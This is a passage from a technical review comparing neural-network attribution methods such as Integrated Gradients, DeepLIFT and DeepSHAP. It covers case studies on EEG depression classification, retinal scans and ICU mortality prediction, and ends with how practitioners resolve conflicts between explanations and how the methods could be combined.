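| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients and permutation | 0.89 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 | 11 |
| DeepSHAP and each of the others | 0.36 to 0.44 | 48 to 55 |

The highest value may be weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Grad-CAM mainly shows which moments matter and can't separate the channels well, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with gradient times input. The channel ranking they label "GradCAM" therefore probably depends heavily on gradient times input, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The match between Integrated Gradients and permutation is better evidence, because permutation doesn't use gradients. It suggests that Integrated Gradients identified the channels whose disruption affects this network most.

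Šarčević and Frid attribute DeepSHAP's low agreement to the methods' different assumptions, and describe Shapley-based methods as modelling how subsets of features interact. But DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass rather than running the network on subsets of channels. Captum, the software they used, implements this pass with the Rescale rule.

The two methods also used different baselines and explained different sets of segments. Integrated Gradients explained 4,000 true-positive segments, while DeepSHAP explained 4,000 test segments that weren't limited to true positives. Šarčević and Frid found that changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients had little effect on its channel ranking, which is some evidence that baselines didn't cause the gap. However, they didn't try the 40 training segments that DeepSHAP used as baselines. Running Integrated Gradients with those baselines on the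 same segments as DeepSHAP would show how much of the gap comes from the methods themselves. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ranked channels very similarly in the study of arousal diagnostics mentioned near the start, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

The low tau also hides some agreement about the most important channels. Integrated Gradients gave the highest scores to T6, O2, F4 and T4, and all four were prominent under DeepSHAP too. Much of the disagreement may therefore concern channels of middling or low importance, whose order can change after small changes in their scores. DeepSHAP's scores were also the most evenly spread, which makes its ranking easier to disturb. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all channels score the same and approaches 1 when one channel has all the credit, was 0.185, compared with 0.216 to 0.234 for the other methods. (The paper calls the lowest value the most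 concentrated, but it means the opposite.)

All these comparisons are of averages over many segments. When Šarčević and Frid looked for short events within the recordings, the scores varied too much across people and the five versions of the network to interpret. Taking absolute values also removed the scores' signs, so two methods could rank a channel equally highly even if its score was evidence for depression under one method and against it under the other.

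### Clinicians' ratings of retinal scans

In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) asked clinicians to judge attribution maps from 13 methods. They trained Inception-v3 on 84,000 optical coherence tomography scans, which show cross-sections of the retina, to distinguish three diseases from healthy eyes. The network classified 99.3% of 1,000 test scans correctly. Ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists then rated each method's maps for 60 scans on a scale from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully relevant).

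| Method | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 3.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.29 |
| SHAP, selected background images | 3.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.50 |
| Gradient times input | 2.50 |
| ε-LRP | 2.50 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 2.47 |
| Occlusion | 1.71 |

Clinicians gave Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT almost the same rating, but this doesn't show that the two methods produced similar maps. If one map highlighted the left half of a diseased area and another highlighted the right half, a clinician might give both a 2.5. Singh and colleagues didn't measure how similar the maps were, and they don't state the baseline for either method. They couldn't test RevealCancel because it was incompatible with their network.

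The difference of 0.03 between the two methods is too small to interpret. Gradient times input and ε-LRP should give the same map on a ReLU network, apart from software details, yet their median ratings for one of the diseases also differed by 0.03.

The ratings are relative, because Singh and colleagues subtracted each clinician's average and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 5. A rating of 2.5 therefore doesn't mean a clinician considered the map half right. The clinicians agreed only moderately with one another. Most correlations between their ratings were around 0.5, and two were slightly negative.

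The SHAP result suggests that the baseline may have mattered more than the choice between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) says that an earlier comparison on the same three diseases used DeepSHAP. If Singh and colleagues also used DeepSHAP, their SHAP and DeepLIFT maps differed mainly in the baseline, and that change raised the median rating by 0.79.

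Clinicians can judge whether a map covers the diseased area, but not whether the network used that area. Guided Backpropagation came second even though, as Singh and colleagues point out, it works largely as an edge detector. The display also influenced the ratings. Some clinicians found the negative scores, drawn in blue, distracting, and the top-rated method, Deep Taylor, shows only positive evidence. A method could therefore receive a lower rating for showing evidence against a diagnosis, even if the network had used that evidence.

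A more practical test is whether the maps help clinicians make better decisions. The same review describes a system that showed ophthalmologists Integrated Gradients maps alongside the network's predictions while they graded diabetic eye disease. They graded more accurately with both than with the predictions alone or with no help. The ophthalmologists were slower with the maps at first, but became faster and more confident with practice. This is good evidence that the maps were useful, but testing whether the benefit was specific to Integrated Gradients would require showing some of the ophthalmologists maps from DeepLIFT or a simple edge detector.

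### Checking software

When theory guarantees that two methods match, comparing them is a good way to find mistakes in the code. For example, a large difference between gradient times input and ε-LRP on the retinal scan network would suggest a software problem or a layer that the proof doesn't cover. This check requires no medical evidence, but passing it wouldn't show that the explanations are medically correct.

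Comparing Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT is a less useful check for bugs on a deep network with biases, because their results can differ even when both are implemented correctly. DeepSHAP's disagreement with the other methods on the EEG data therefore doesn't indicate a bug. Measuring each method's completeness error would be a better test.

### Trusting a map

Many applied studies use only one method and judge the result by how plausible it seems. The survey *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (2023) reports that EEG researchers mostly use DeepLIFT to check whether a network's reasoning fits known physiology. In one example, DeepLIFT showed that the convolutional network EEGNet focused on electrodes near the brain regions involved in each task.

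*ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2019) used DeepLIFT in the same way on a convolutional network that predicts deaths in intensive care. The network learned from 22 types of information about 22,413 patients over their first 48 hours in the unit. It predicted a 58% risk of death for one 20-year-old patient, who did die. With the average patient data as the baseline, DeepLIFT gave large positive scores to the patient's abnormal results on a coma scale and a large negative score to their age. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez consider the score for age sensible, since young patients are more likely to survive.

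A second method could show whether these scores depend on DeepLIFT's rules. The network receives constant facts such as age 48 times, once for each hour, and DeepLIFT sometimes gave copies of the same fact scores with opposite signs. Two methods could divide the credit among the copies differently but agree on the total for age, so researchers should add up the copies' scores before comparing methods.

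Matching totals would give us more reason to believe that the scores weren't due to a peculiarity of one method. To trust the map, we would also want to know that changing the highest-scoring inputs affects the prediction as expected. In the EEG study, permutation provides some evidence of this for whole channels.

Researchers can also choose a method by testing it on similar data with a known answer. Mamalakis and colleagues did this for climate research, using the images of circles and squares described earlier. They then applied the attribution methods to climate simulations to see whether the same strengths and weaknesses appeared in a more typical prediction task. They note that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients may work well on fairly shallow, fully connected networks if an input of zero carries no information. In climate data, zero often does carry information. If the inputs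 are departures from the average temperature, for instance, zero means that a region's temperature is average, which may be important for a forecast.

In *Towards Best Practice of Interpreting Deep Learning Models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) evaluate seven methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, across several networks and datasets for brain-computer interfaces, which translate EEG signals into commands. They also propose procedures for making explanations of single recordings understandable and trustworthy. Single recordings are a harder test than the averages in the depression study because random errors have less chance to cancel out.

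### Making claims about the world

Attributions describe only the network, even when they are accurate and agree. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez cite a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors had treated these patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. Accurate attribution methods would all attribute the lower predicted risk to asthma, but a doctor would be dangerously wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

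The depression study has similar problems. The male patients were on average nine years older than the healthy men, so the network may have learned signs of age. The healthy participants took no psychiatric medication, so if the patients did, the network could also have learned the effects of the drugs. In either case, all five methods might correctly identify channels that the network used but that have little to do with depression.

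Šarčević and Frid support their findings by comparing them with earlier EEG studies, which report changes in frontal and posterior activity in depression. This support is weak because the highlighted channels are spread over frontal, temporal and posterior regions, and earlier studies have reported many different changes without reaching a consensus. Šarčević and Frid accept that their results are exploratory and don't establish biomarkers. Finding the same pattern in new patients matched for age and medication would be stronger evidence.

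In genomics, laboratory experiments can provide more direct evidence. Suppose Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both highlight a short DNA motif when applied to a network that predicts where a protein binds. A biologist can mutate the motif in living cells and measure whether binding falls. If it does, the experiment supports the claim that the motif matters, whether or not the two methods agreed. Their agreement is still useful for deciding which motifs to test first.

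### How practitioners handle conflicts

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs. Almost all thought the scores could not be compared across methods.

The researchers then measured disagreement on four datasets: criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. They tested six methods, including Integrated Gradients but not DeepLIFT or Conductance. Photographs made up 1,449 of the roughly 10,700 examples they explained, and the only convolutional network was ResNet-18. Their results are therefore better evidence that disagreement is a general problem than of how often explanations of convolutional networks conflict.

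On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. This measure is very strict, because adding one new word at the top of a list moves every other word out of position, even though the two lists still share 10 of 11 words. But some conflicts went beyond small shifts in rank, and on the criminal records, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some people.

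In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 participants, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in only 7%. Their most common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%). Those who chose Integrated Gradients mostly did so because they thought its paper was better.

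Fourteen of the study's 25 participants reported encountering conflicts between explanations in their everyday work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using their favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear solution, and two used measures of how accurately an explanation describes the model. The paper's figure of 86% for participants who relied on such rules or were uncertain is a share of these 14, not of all 25.

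Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is especially risky because it can hide the mistakes that explanations are supposed to reveal. One participant took a better approach, saying the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare a person with a baseline or understand the model's behaviour near that person's data. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

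This is right when two methods answer different questions, but it can also excuse a poor method. Once users have decided what they want to know, such as how much the logit will fall if a certain region is removed, they can test which method predicts it better. Choosing the test is also difficult. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such metrics on tabular data, notes that there are so many that users are unsure how to proceed.

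### Averages and votes

A user can combine several methods instead of choosing one. Šarčević and Frid merged the channel rankings from their five methods into a consensus ranking, in which T6 and O2 came first, followed by F4, Fz and T4. They emphasise that these channels recurred even though the methods differ.

Averaging the maps from several methods reduces random errors, such as those from a random choice of baselines. Fixing the rule for combining the maps in advance also prevents researchers from picking the map they like best. If the methods work in very different ways, a result they share is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them.

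These benefits depend on the methods making different mistakes. Suppose that three methods each judge which of two channels matters more, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of cases. If two of the methods always give the same answer, they win every vote, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the third method has no influence.

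Adding a near-copy of one map can make an average of maps less accurate. Suppose two maps have independent errors with the same variance, σ². Their average has an error variance of 0.5σ². If we add an exact copy of the first map, its error counts twice, and the variance rises to (4 + 1)/9 · σ², or about 0.56σ².

The EEG consensus may have this problem. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and permutation produced very similar rankings, so together they could outweigh DeepSHAP and occlusion. Counting Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM separately is a concern if their rankings reflect much the same gradient calculation. Permutation works differently, so there is a stronger case for counting it separately. A high correlation alone doesn't show that two methods duplicate each other, because accurate methods with independent errors would also agree. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to compare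 the methods' errors on a task with a known answer.

A vote among methods can also remove a correct result. In the earlier example of the minimum of 1 and 3, RevealCancel gave the larger number a score of 0.5, while three other methods gave it 0. The average of the four scores is 0.125 and the median is 0, so a user looking for inputs that work together would do better to rely on RevealCancel alone.

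An average of attributions also needs a clear meaning. If all the attributions are complete and share a target and baseline, their average is complete. However, an average of Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient measures neither contribution nor sensitivity, because it mixes the two.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead, by training it so that explanation methods agree more. The paper argues that developers should be able to control the amount of disagreement, because users have little basis for deciding which explanation to trust when the methods disagree. It treats explanations as one signal among several for finding faults in a model, not as proof that the model is right.

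Increasing agreement between the methods could make a system easier to work with, but that agreement would be weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. For example, training can increase agreement by making the model more nearly linear. Removing the biases, as Hesse and colleagues did, also increases agreement between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, but running both then gives the user no independent check.
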